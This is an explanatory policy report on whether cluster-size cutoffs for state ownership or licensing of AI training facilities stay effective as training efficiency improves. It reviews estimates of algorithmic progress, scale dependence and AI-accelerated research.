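# Training Efficiency and Cluster-Size Cutoffs for State Ownership or Licensing of AI Facilities

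## What does a cluster-size cutoff measure, and how can better training methods undermine it?

A training cluster is a group of specialised computer chips joined by fast networking so that they can all work on the same AI model at once. Training a model means running large amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. In March 2025 the largest cluster was Colossus, owned by xAI (now SpaceXAI). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power, roughly what 250,000 households use. The research group Epoch AI estimated that by November 2026 the largest site had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, more power than the city of San Diego uses on average (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

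Some proposals would have the state own sites like these, or require a licence to run one, and leave smaller clusters in private hands. Such a rule needs a cutoff, the size above which a facility must be state-owned or licensed. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. A cutoff set just below the cluster size needed to train the most powerful models one year may be far above the size needed to match them a few years later.

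There are sensible reasons to regulate only the largest sites. There are few of them, and according to Epoch AI's data, every one that held the size record between August 2024 and May 2026 belongs to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceXAI. These sites cost tens of billions of dollars to build and are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes following their construction through satellite images and public permits.

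*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the broader case for governing AI through computing power. Chips are physical goods, so their owner can lock other people out and an inspector can count them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models spread by copying. A small number of firms also dominate the key steps in making chips. The paper compares chips to uranium for these reasons, though it acknowledges that someone could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant.

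The largest clusters also tend to produce the strongest models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that whoever spends most on computing usually reaches new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. A high cutoff also exempts small companies, universities and individual researchers, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, counts as an advantage.

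### Chips, capacity and training compute

Chips and megawatts are the easiest things for a regulator to count, but the computing power each provides grows as hardware improves. Pilz and colleagues found that in the leading clusters, performance per chip rose 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, and performance per watt rose 1.34-fold. At that rate, a cutoff set in megawatts allows about four times as much computing after five years, even if training methods don't improve.

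Cluster capacity is the number of operations a cluster can perform per second, written FLOP/s, where one FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip. NVIDIA (2024) lists it at 2,000 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format if the chip can skip zeros in the data, and at half that, or about 10^15 FLOP/s, if it can't. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore has a capacity of about 10^20 FLOP/s. It needs about 138 megawatts, using the allowances for servers and cooling in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The same chips can perform twice as many operations per second in a coarser 8-bit format, so a rule in FLOP/s has to name the format.

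Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, counted in FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, capacity is the car's top speed.

A rule about facilities almost has to use capacity, or chips or megawatts as a stand-in for it. A building has a size before anyone has trained anything there, while training compute belongs to a model, and one site may host many training runs. But capacity is a blunt guide to what goes on inside. Most AI computing goes into running finished models for users, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out, so a capacity cutoff also covers sites where nobody trains anything notable. What a model can do depends much more on its training compute, and the two quantities are related by simple arithmetic:

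training compute = cluster capacity × share of capacity actually used × seconds of training

Epoch AI uses this formula to estimate the training compute of models whose developers disclose only their hardware. The middle term, the share of peak performance that the chips achieve, is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

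The best-known official figures for both quantities come from Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). The order created no licence, and both numbers were provisional until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The following month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP.

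With the order's two numbers in the formula, a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s at 40% use performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations each second and reaches 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The run takes 39 days at 30% use and 23 days at 50%. A cluster a tenth the size, about 10,000 H100s, needs about 289 days for the same run at 40% use.

A cap on capacity therefore sets a minimum time for a training run without limiting its total compute. Nine and a half months is slow but feasible for a developer willing to finish late. A state that wants to limit the training compute of privately trained models has to limit the length of runs as well, or count training compute directly. This gap exists even if training methods never improve.

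### What an efficiency gain does to the line

Training methods do improve, though. The effect can be shown on a graph with training compute along the bottom, each step ten times the last, and capability, measured by some test, up the side. For any given method, the curve rises to the right because more compute produces a better model. In a newsletter on what it calls software progress, Epoch AI shows a better method, such as a new model design or a cleaner set of training data, shifting the whole curve to the left. Every capability on the curve then takes less compute than before.

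That fall in the training compute needed for a given capability is called a training efficiency gain. By most estimates, the gain is severalfold each year. The term includes gains from better algorithms and data but not from faster or cheaper chips, which let a developer buy more FLOP without changing what each FLOP achieves.

The size of the shift is called the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older method's compute must be multiplied to match the newer method's performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as f(C), where the old method uses compute C and the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). With a gain of 10, a run of 10^25 FLOP using the new method matches a run of 10^26 FLOP using the old one. Because f depends on C, the gain can differ between small runs and large ones, in which case the curve changes slope as it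 shifts.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures an improvement's compute-equivalent gain by finding a smaller model with the improvement that outperforms a larger model without it on a given test. If the larger model used five times as much training compute, the gain is at least a factor of five on that test. The gain may be different on another test.

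Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains it as the raw computation a developer would have needed for the same performance without algorithmic innovation. A run of 10^25 FLOP with a tenfold efficiency gain has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, but under a law that counts operations it is still a 10^25 FLOP run.

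The table applies this to the earlier example, showing how long clusters of three sizes, at 40% use, take to match a model that originally needed 10^26 FLOP. For simplicity, it assumes that all three get the same gain.

| Cluster capacity | Rough number of H100s | No efficiency gain | Gain of 10 | Gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
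| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | about 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

After a tenfold gain in training efficiency, the cluster with 10,000 chips can train what the cluster with 100,000 chips could train before. Its computing capacity has not changed, so a regulator who counts chips, megawatts or FLOP/s will not detect the gain.

Large clusters have gained from better training methods too. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, in which a given capability gets cheaper and more people can reach it, from a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more capability for everyone, including the biggest spender. Their model works in dollars, so it includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. In one of their examples, training for a standard image-recognition task cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Thousands of people could afford it by then, but the companies with the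 largest budgets had moved on to harder tasks.

### Two assumptions behind any size cutoff

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets out what a rule of this kind depends on. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a stricter regime in mind: an international ban on training runs above a certain size, with all but the smallest clusters under monitoring. The conditions carry over to state ownership and licensing with little change:

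- Dangerous capability needs a large site.
- Whatever a smaller site can train is tolerable.

These two claims can fail for different reasons. The first is about engineering. A long run can make it false, as the arithmetic above shows, and so can a run spread over several small clusters or an efficiency gain. The second is a judgement about how much harm a society will tolerate, and it can be wrong on the day the rule takes effect. Executive Order 14110 set the reporting threshold for biology at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. A cluster of 1,000 H100s reaches that in about three days, so a cutoff at 100,000 chips would miss such a model from the start, even if it were dangerous.

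Efficiency gains weaken both assumptions. Barnett writes that developers on monitored clusters can then build dangerous models with training runs below the permitted size, so governments must lower the limit, and that clusters too small to monitor become big enough to train such models. If efficiency improves far enough, a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and Barnett thinks governing AI through computing hardware would then probably become infeasible.

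A state can lower the cutoff as training methods improve, but each reduction gives up some of the advantages of targeting only the largest sites. At Colossus's price per chip, a cluster of 10,000 H100s costs around $350 million, which far more companies can afford than a site worth tens of billions. It needs about 14 megawatts, and Epoch AI warns that data centers under 100 megawatts are harder to find. A state that keeps lowering the cutoff ends up trying to own or license many ordinary-looking buildings.

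How much this matters depends on what the state fears. If the concern is whichever models are strongest at a given date, the performance effect helps the rule, because the largest sites keep moving ahead and a cutoff that stays near the top of the size range still covers them. If the concern is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that ability is just as harmful when a below-cutoff cluster produces it three years later, even if someone else has a stronger model by then.

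Pilz, Heim and Brown see some value in the delay. Large developers would encounter a dangerous ability first and could use the interval to warn governments and build defences, for instance by using a strong model to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. They conclude that oversight of the largest users of computing can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". For a given ability, how long that lasts depends mainly on how fast the amount of computing needed to reach it falls.

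## How fast does the training compute needed for a given capability fall?

Central estimates of how fast the required training compute falls range from about 3× to about 60× a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year from now at the slower rate, and less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP at the faster one. The most useful single figure is probably 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

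Researchers get nearly all of these numbers from models that developers have already released. They need each model's release date, its training compute and some measure of what it can do. Developers often keep the compute secret, and most tests stop being informative within a year or two because new models get almost everything right. Controlled experiments, in which researchers retrain old and new designs side by side, avoid some of these problems but have so far used very small training runs.

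### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and had enough information to use 231. Each had a score for how well it predicted the next piece of text in one of three standard collections, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. This score is called a loss, and lower is better.

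They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

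Ho and colleagues then added time to the equation by assuming that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data more useful at a steady exponential rate. Under this assumption, a model with N parameters published in year Y performs as if it had N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) parameters by the standards of a reference year Y₀, and a similar term applies to data. They fitted the equation to the 231 models to estimate a growth rate for each term. The sum of the two rates is the growth rate of effective compute.

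By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a fall of about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which people usually round to 3×. The true uncertainty is wider because the equation itself could be wrong. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of it, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months. After an update to the data, Epoch AI now gives the interval for the main estimate as 1.5× to 64× a year.

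The estimate covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but not post-training, when developers teach it to follow instructions or reason step by step. The equation also cannot distinguish better algorithms from better data, though a drop in the compute needed weakens a cutoff equally whichever caused it.

Progress was uneven. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design that came to dominate language modelling, by itself cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). That reduction equals nearly two years of average progress.

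They also warn against extrapolating the trend too far. It implies a total gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023, but they saw no gain as large as 10,000× in their data. They don't think their results show that extremely small models can match much larger ones, now or in the future.

### An objection to the historical estimate

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the equation's assumption that algorithms depend only on the year, so that all developers have the same ones at a given time. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic could not have had better algorithms than xAI in 2025, and that xAI could not have had better ones than a university.

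The assumption matters because developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods also use more data, some of the improvement from their methods is wrongly attributed to the extra data, and the estimate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if they use less data.

Whitfill sees some sign of the latter. The exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The rate of progress in using data is the yearly improvement in the data term divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large.

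That factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not the yearly multiple. If it applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, and a fixed cutoff would erode very slowly.

Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when better methods went with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they went with larger ones (+0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to guess. In the newsletter, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper.

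The objection weakens the case for 3× without supplying a better number. Newer estimates depend on it less, because they compare models more directly.

### Putting newer models on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with short-lived tests by combining 38 of them into a single scale. Many models have scores on several of the tests, which makes it possible to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty together. The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and its GPT-5 is at 2.65.

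To get from capability to efficiency, they used a simple relationship:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. They estimated k within families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Holding the methods constant avoids part of Whitfill's problem. But only three families had enough data, all of them Llama models from Meta, with four models in each.

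Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate depends heavily on which model family is used to measure k. It is 5× a year with the original Llama models, 4× with Llama 2 and 20× with Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to discard it.

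In an appendix, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate the fall more directly. They picked a narrow band of capability, found the first model in it, and looked for later models in the same band that used less compute than any before them. Across ten overlapping bands, the median fall was about 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 400×. The estimate was 300× a year for the band from 1.3 to 1.6 but only 10× for the band from 1.4 to 1.7, even though the two bands share two-thirds of their range. Each band contains so few models that adding or removing one can change the result completely. Ho and colleagues call the method "quite unreliable" and use it only as a check.

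### Scher's level-by-level estimate

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, takes the direct approach as the main one. Scher finds it odd to dismiss it for lack of data when the alternative rests on a slope from 12 Llama models. The method has four steps:

1. Fix a level of capability, such as a score of at least 40 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests.
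2. List the models that reach that level in order of release, with Epoch AI's estimate of each one's training compute.
3. Keep the first model, and after it only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Plot the remaining models with release date along the bottom and training compute up the side, each step ten times the last, and fit a straight line. A line that drops one step a year means a tenfold yearly fall.

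Scher did this for every fifth point on the index, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The results differ greatly between levels.

| Minimum score | Models on the line | First and last model | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 9× |
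| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 6× |

The median of these slopes is 16× a year, so the compute requirement halves about every three months. Scher also took a weighted mean, choosing the weights by judgement and giving zero weight to levels of 50 and above, where each line is fitted to only two models a few weeks apart. The weighted mean is 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×.

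The median is a better guide than the mean, because level 45 alone raises the weighted mean from about 25× to 57×. Still, nine of the twelve levels show a fall of more than 10× a year, and only one shows a fall of less than 3×.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored it with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an 11× reduction, or roughly 46× per year. A halving every six years, the slow case that follows from Whitfill's objection, would have cut the compute by only about 7% in that time. The comparison isn't quite fair to Whitfill, because part of the newer model's score comes from post-training, which the 2012–2023 estimate excludes, but a regulator can't exclude those gains.

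### The dispute over Scher's numbers

One critic in the online discussion of Scher's post argued that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Many people in the field believe that both developers made up for inefficient methods by using large amounts of compute. Starting from an inefficient model makes the next comparable one look like a large advance in efficiency.

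When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Required compute also falls steeply at levels 30, 35 and 40, where neither model determines the trend. The critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but noted that the drop in the mean was still large for the removal of two data points.

The critic objected more broadly that a sound method should not give answers that vary so widely. When Scher used only Epoch AI's most confident compute estimates, the slopes ranged from 1.15× to about 19,000× a year. Adding less certain estimates, including one for Grok 4, produced a slope of more than 10^16× a year at one capability level. Ho gives a similar example in the newsletter. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace held for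 a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

Scher answered that the scatter is a reason to doubt any particular figure, but that even the lower results mostly exceed 3×. That seems right but incomplete. The median changes little when Scher uses only the most certain compute estimates (13×) or only models released since July 2024 (just under 17×), but including every model with a compute estimate, however uncertain, raises it to 70×.

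Stability doesn't rule out a bias that affects all the levels, though, and several are plausible. The method keeps the models with the lowest compute at each level, so it also picks out models with underestimated compute. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200× a year because of a couple of wrong entries. The data also lack weak early models. GPT-4 appears as the first model to score 5, but a model trained with less compute had probably done so before, so the line for that level starts too high. OpenAI's o1 is missing because nobody has a good estimate of its compute. Scher thinks it may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, which would make that line less steep.

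The critic added that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests and test questions leak into training data over time. A newer model can then match an older one's score without being as useful. Ho also takes this objection seriously but thinks it should lower the estimates only slightly, because models apply some of what they learn to new tasks.

Another objection is that some of the apparent saving in training has shifted to the cost of using the model. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, which lets them reach high scores with less training but takes more compute at each use. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model produced about 60 million tokens (pieces of words) to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that this cost $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

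Scher replied that these running costs are too small to matter for catastrophic risks, and cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic agreed for tasks that cheap, but thought running costs would matter for the most economically valuable work. If the state sets a cutoff because it fears one successful attack, a model that costs ten times more to run is no safer. But if it fears that a private company will replace much of a workforce, running costs limit how many workers a company with a small cluster can replace.

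Scher and the critic ended up fairly close. The critic accepted that 3× is too low for this kind of progress. Scher forecast that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall 20× over the year to September 2026, and the critic forecast about 13×, though the critic thought test scores would exaggerate the real gain. Scher's 80% interval for the yearly rate is 2× to 200×.

### A best guess of 10× a year

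Ho, a lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, weighed all of this evidence in the newsletter and estimated 10× a year, including post-training. Ho's 80% interval is 2× to 50×, and Ho admits that he might give different numbers on another day.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central figure per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023, scaling law with a time term | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
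| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Combined capability scale, with k from three Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct check | Ten overlapping bands of capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher | Twelve capability levels, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted mean) | 2× to 30,000× across levels |
| Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter | Judgement from the published evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× |

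The main evidence for several-fold yearly progress is that methods with different weaknesses give similar results. Ho also points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after about the same amount of training compute. Using the scores of other GPT models, Ho calculates that this amounts to a yearly efficiency gain of 2× to 5×.

A rate of 10× a year sounds too high over many years. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Ho suspects that better training data, including data generated by stronger models, explains most of the difference in efficiency. Ho also cites an estimate that early reasoning models then added a gain of roughly 10× on science and mathematics tests, which the 2024 study could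 not have captured.

For present-day models, 3× a year is probably too low an estimate and 60× is probably too high. The range matters as much as the central estimate, because a tenfold fall in the compute needed takes more than three years at 2× a year but about seven months at 50×.

### Catching up with the frontier and moving it

Scher separates two quantities that people call "algorithmic progress." Catch-up progress is how fast the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Progress at the frontier is how fast better methods raise the capabilities of the strongest models, for a given growth in compute.

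Researchers can, in principle, measure catch-up directly by comparing the compute first used to reach a capability with the smaller amount someone else later uses to reach it. They can only estimate frontier progress, because measuring it would require knowing how well the methods of 2012 would have performed with the compute of 2025, and nobody built such a model. To make the estimate, they train small models with old methods and extrapolate.

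Followers have some advantages that the leader lacks. They know the goal is possible, often know roughly how the leader reached it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs (distillation). But if extra compute adds very little capability at the frontier, even a modest improvement in methods can substitute for a large amount of compute there. The catch-up rate can therefore be faster or slower than the frontier rate, though Scher's reasons mostly favour faster catch-up.

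A cluster-size cutoff works as long as nobody with a smaller cluster can match what the covered sites have already achieved, whether by inventing new methods or by copying. Estimates that exclude distilled models therefore omit part of what a regulator needs to know. The main estimate in Ho and colleagues (2025), 6×, excludes them, but including them changes the result only slightly, to about 5×.

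Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached level 45 with roughly a tenth of the compute. Developers didn't discover a tenfold improvement in that week, so a researcher measuring scientific progress has good reason to treat the pair as a distortion. But a state that had set its cutoff by Grok 3's compute would have found it roughly ten times too high within days. The critic suggested separate estimates for catching up with wasteful leaders and with efficient ones. A regulator would need both, because the first developer to reach a dangerous capability may be wasteful or efficient.

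Frontier progress matters if the concern is the strongest models at a given date, but it can't show when a smaller cluster will be enough to train a model with a particular capability.

### Whether AI research by AI is changing the rate

An average over past years is a poor guide if AI systems are now speeding up the research that produces efficiency gains. The older data show no clear acceleration. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced change only at the start of 2017, though their test could have missed smaller changes.

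Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the capabilities of the strongest models grew almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before. That growth reflects both larger training runs and better methods. Their procedure falsely detected a change in 38% of simulated cases where nothing had changed.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. In the paper's model, this requires AI to become able to do a growing share of research tasks while also needing less and less compute for the tasks it can already do. Without the efficiency gains, the same chips would have to cover more work, and with efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need humans would limit the pace of research.

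Both kinds of progress must also outpace the rising difficulty of research as easy discoveries run out. Tadepalli tests this for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at the leading AI companies. The ratio must exceed 1, and the central estimate is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations that vary all the inputs. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of such acceleration actually happening, and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck.

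The rate of efficiency progress is also the model's largest source of uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of that uncertainty, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together. In the model, acceleration never happens when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, and happens 85% of the time when progress is in the fastest fifth.

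Tadepalli's central rate, about 2.5× a year, is lower than Ho's 10×, but half of its weight comes from the fall in the compute needed to run models rather than train them. The other half comes from estimates of training efficiency that include the 2024 study but not Scher's. The rate serves a different purpose and gives little reason to revise the estimates of catch-up.

Reports from inside the companies conflict. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's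 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true if AI's help has mainly offset the growing difficulty of research, or if the situation changed during the autumn.

The evidence for a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of the company that METR published on November 5. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3× to 3×. It thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

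METR's finding is about the frontier at one company and may not apply to developers who are catching up. It would apply if developers with smaller clusters can rent the strongest models to do their research, or can train on their outputs. If Anthropic and its rivals keep their best systems and methods to themselves, the leaders could pull further ahead while everyone else catches up at the old pace. The newest models in Scher's data date from September 2025, just before the speed-up METR describes, so a cutoff based on that data assumes that AI-assisted research has not made catch-up faster.

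## Do smaller clusters gain as much as large ones?

The estimates so far give the same rate of efficiency gain for developers of every size. Ho and colleagues, for instance, assume that better methods don't change the slope k, so a run of 10^22 FLOP gains as much as one of 10^26 FLOP. If better methods also make the slope steeper, larger runs gain more, a possibility they left for future work.

Small training experiments suggest that whether smaller clusters gain as much as large ones depends on the source of the gain. The biggest change in model design of the past decade helped large runs much more than small ones, while better filtering of training data seems to help small runs at least as much. But the experiments don't cover the cheapest way for a small developer to catch up, which is to build on a stronger model someone else has trained.

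### Taking a modern model apart

The 2024 study of language models implied a total efficiency gain of about 22,000× over roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, last revised in November 2026, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the improvements that produced it. They trained a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

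The largest efficiency gain from a single component was 1.87×, which came from rescaling the signals inside the model before each layer's main computation instead of after it. AdamW, a common rule for adjusting the parameters during training, improved efficiency 1.67× over an older rule. A newer way of marking word order gave a gain of 1.44×, and a newer activation function (a simple formula inside each layer) gave 1.17×. Changing the schedule for the size of each adjustment changed efficiency by less than 5%.

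The combined effect of these gains is also smaller than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components back at once, the model's efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, although the separate results implied 3.55. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gave a total of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. They attribute the gap to the way parts of a design fit one another. A Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines exaggerates how much engines have improved.

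Other improvements are hard to test at this size. Published results suggest that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, give a gain of about 2×, better datasets about 3×, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6×. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these gains come to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

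Most of the missing factor may come from the size of the runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted the same kind of curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^−α

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α sets how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one.

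Differences this small matter a great deal over many orders of magnitude of compute. Setting the two losses equal and solving for compute shows that the older Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows in proportion to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33, where C is the Transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in C roughly doubles the advantage. In the experiments, the modern Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9× at about 10^15 FLOP to 29× near the top of the tested range. Extrapolation gives about 77× at the compute typical of 2017, and 352× for the older Transformer at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's compute budget for 2023.

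The other scale-dependent change is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. OpenAI researchers published influential advice on this, known as Kaplan scaling, in 2020. In 2022, Google DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that following this advice made large models too big for the amount of data they were trained on. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the correction using a published equation, without training models to test it. The estimated gain is about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and more than 40× at 10^25.

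Improvements that work equally well at every size contribute another factor of 2.6, bringing the total efficiency gain at 2023 compute to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. At 10^16 FLOP the total might be only 20×, less than the 32× credited to a decade of hardware progress.

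### What this means for a cutoff

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large computing budgets gain more from new algorithms than small ones do. A cluster below the cutoff may still catch up, because the gain at the top of the range is the one that matters for a cutoff.

Suppose a new method has a gain of 10 for capabilities that used to take 10^24 FLOP and a gain of 100 for those that used to take 10^26. A developer with only 10^24 FLOP can now match the old 10^26 model. If the trend continues, a developer with 10^26 FLOP can reach what would have taken about 10^30 with the old method. The gap between the two developers has widened, but a state that wanted to keep the old 10^26 capability inside covered sites has still failed.

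Scale dependence does change how much past progress a regulator should expect to see again. Suppose the industry had switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing else, but trained larger Transformers every year. Each year's model would beat an LSTM by a larger factor than the last, so a researcher who measured from the LSTM would report steady algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, uses this example to argue that much of the historical trend is an artefact of how progress is measured.

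Gundlach and colleagues quantify the effect with a series of increasingly large modern Transformers that all use mixture of experts. How fast their efficiency gain grows depends on the baseline. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×.

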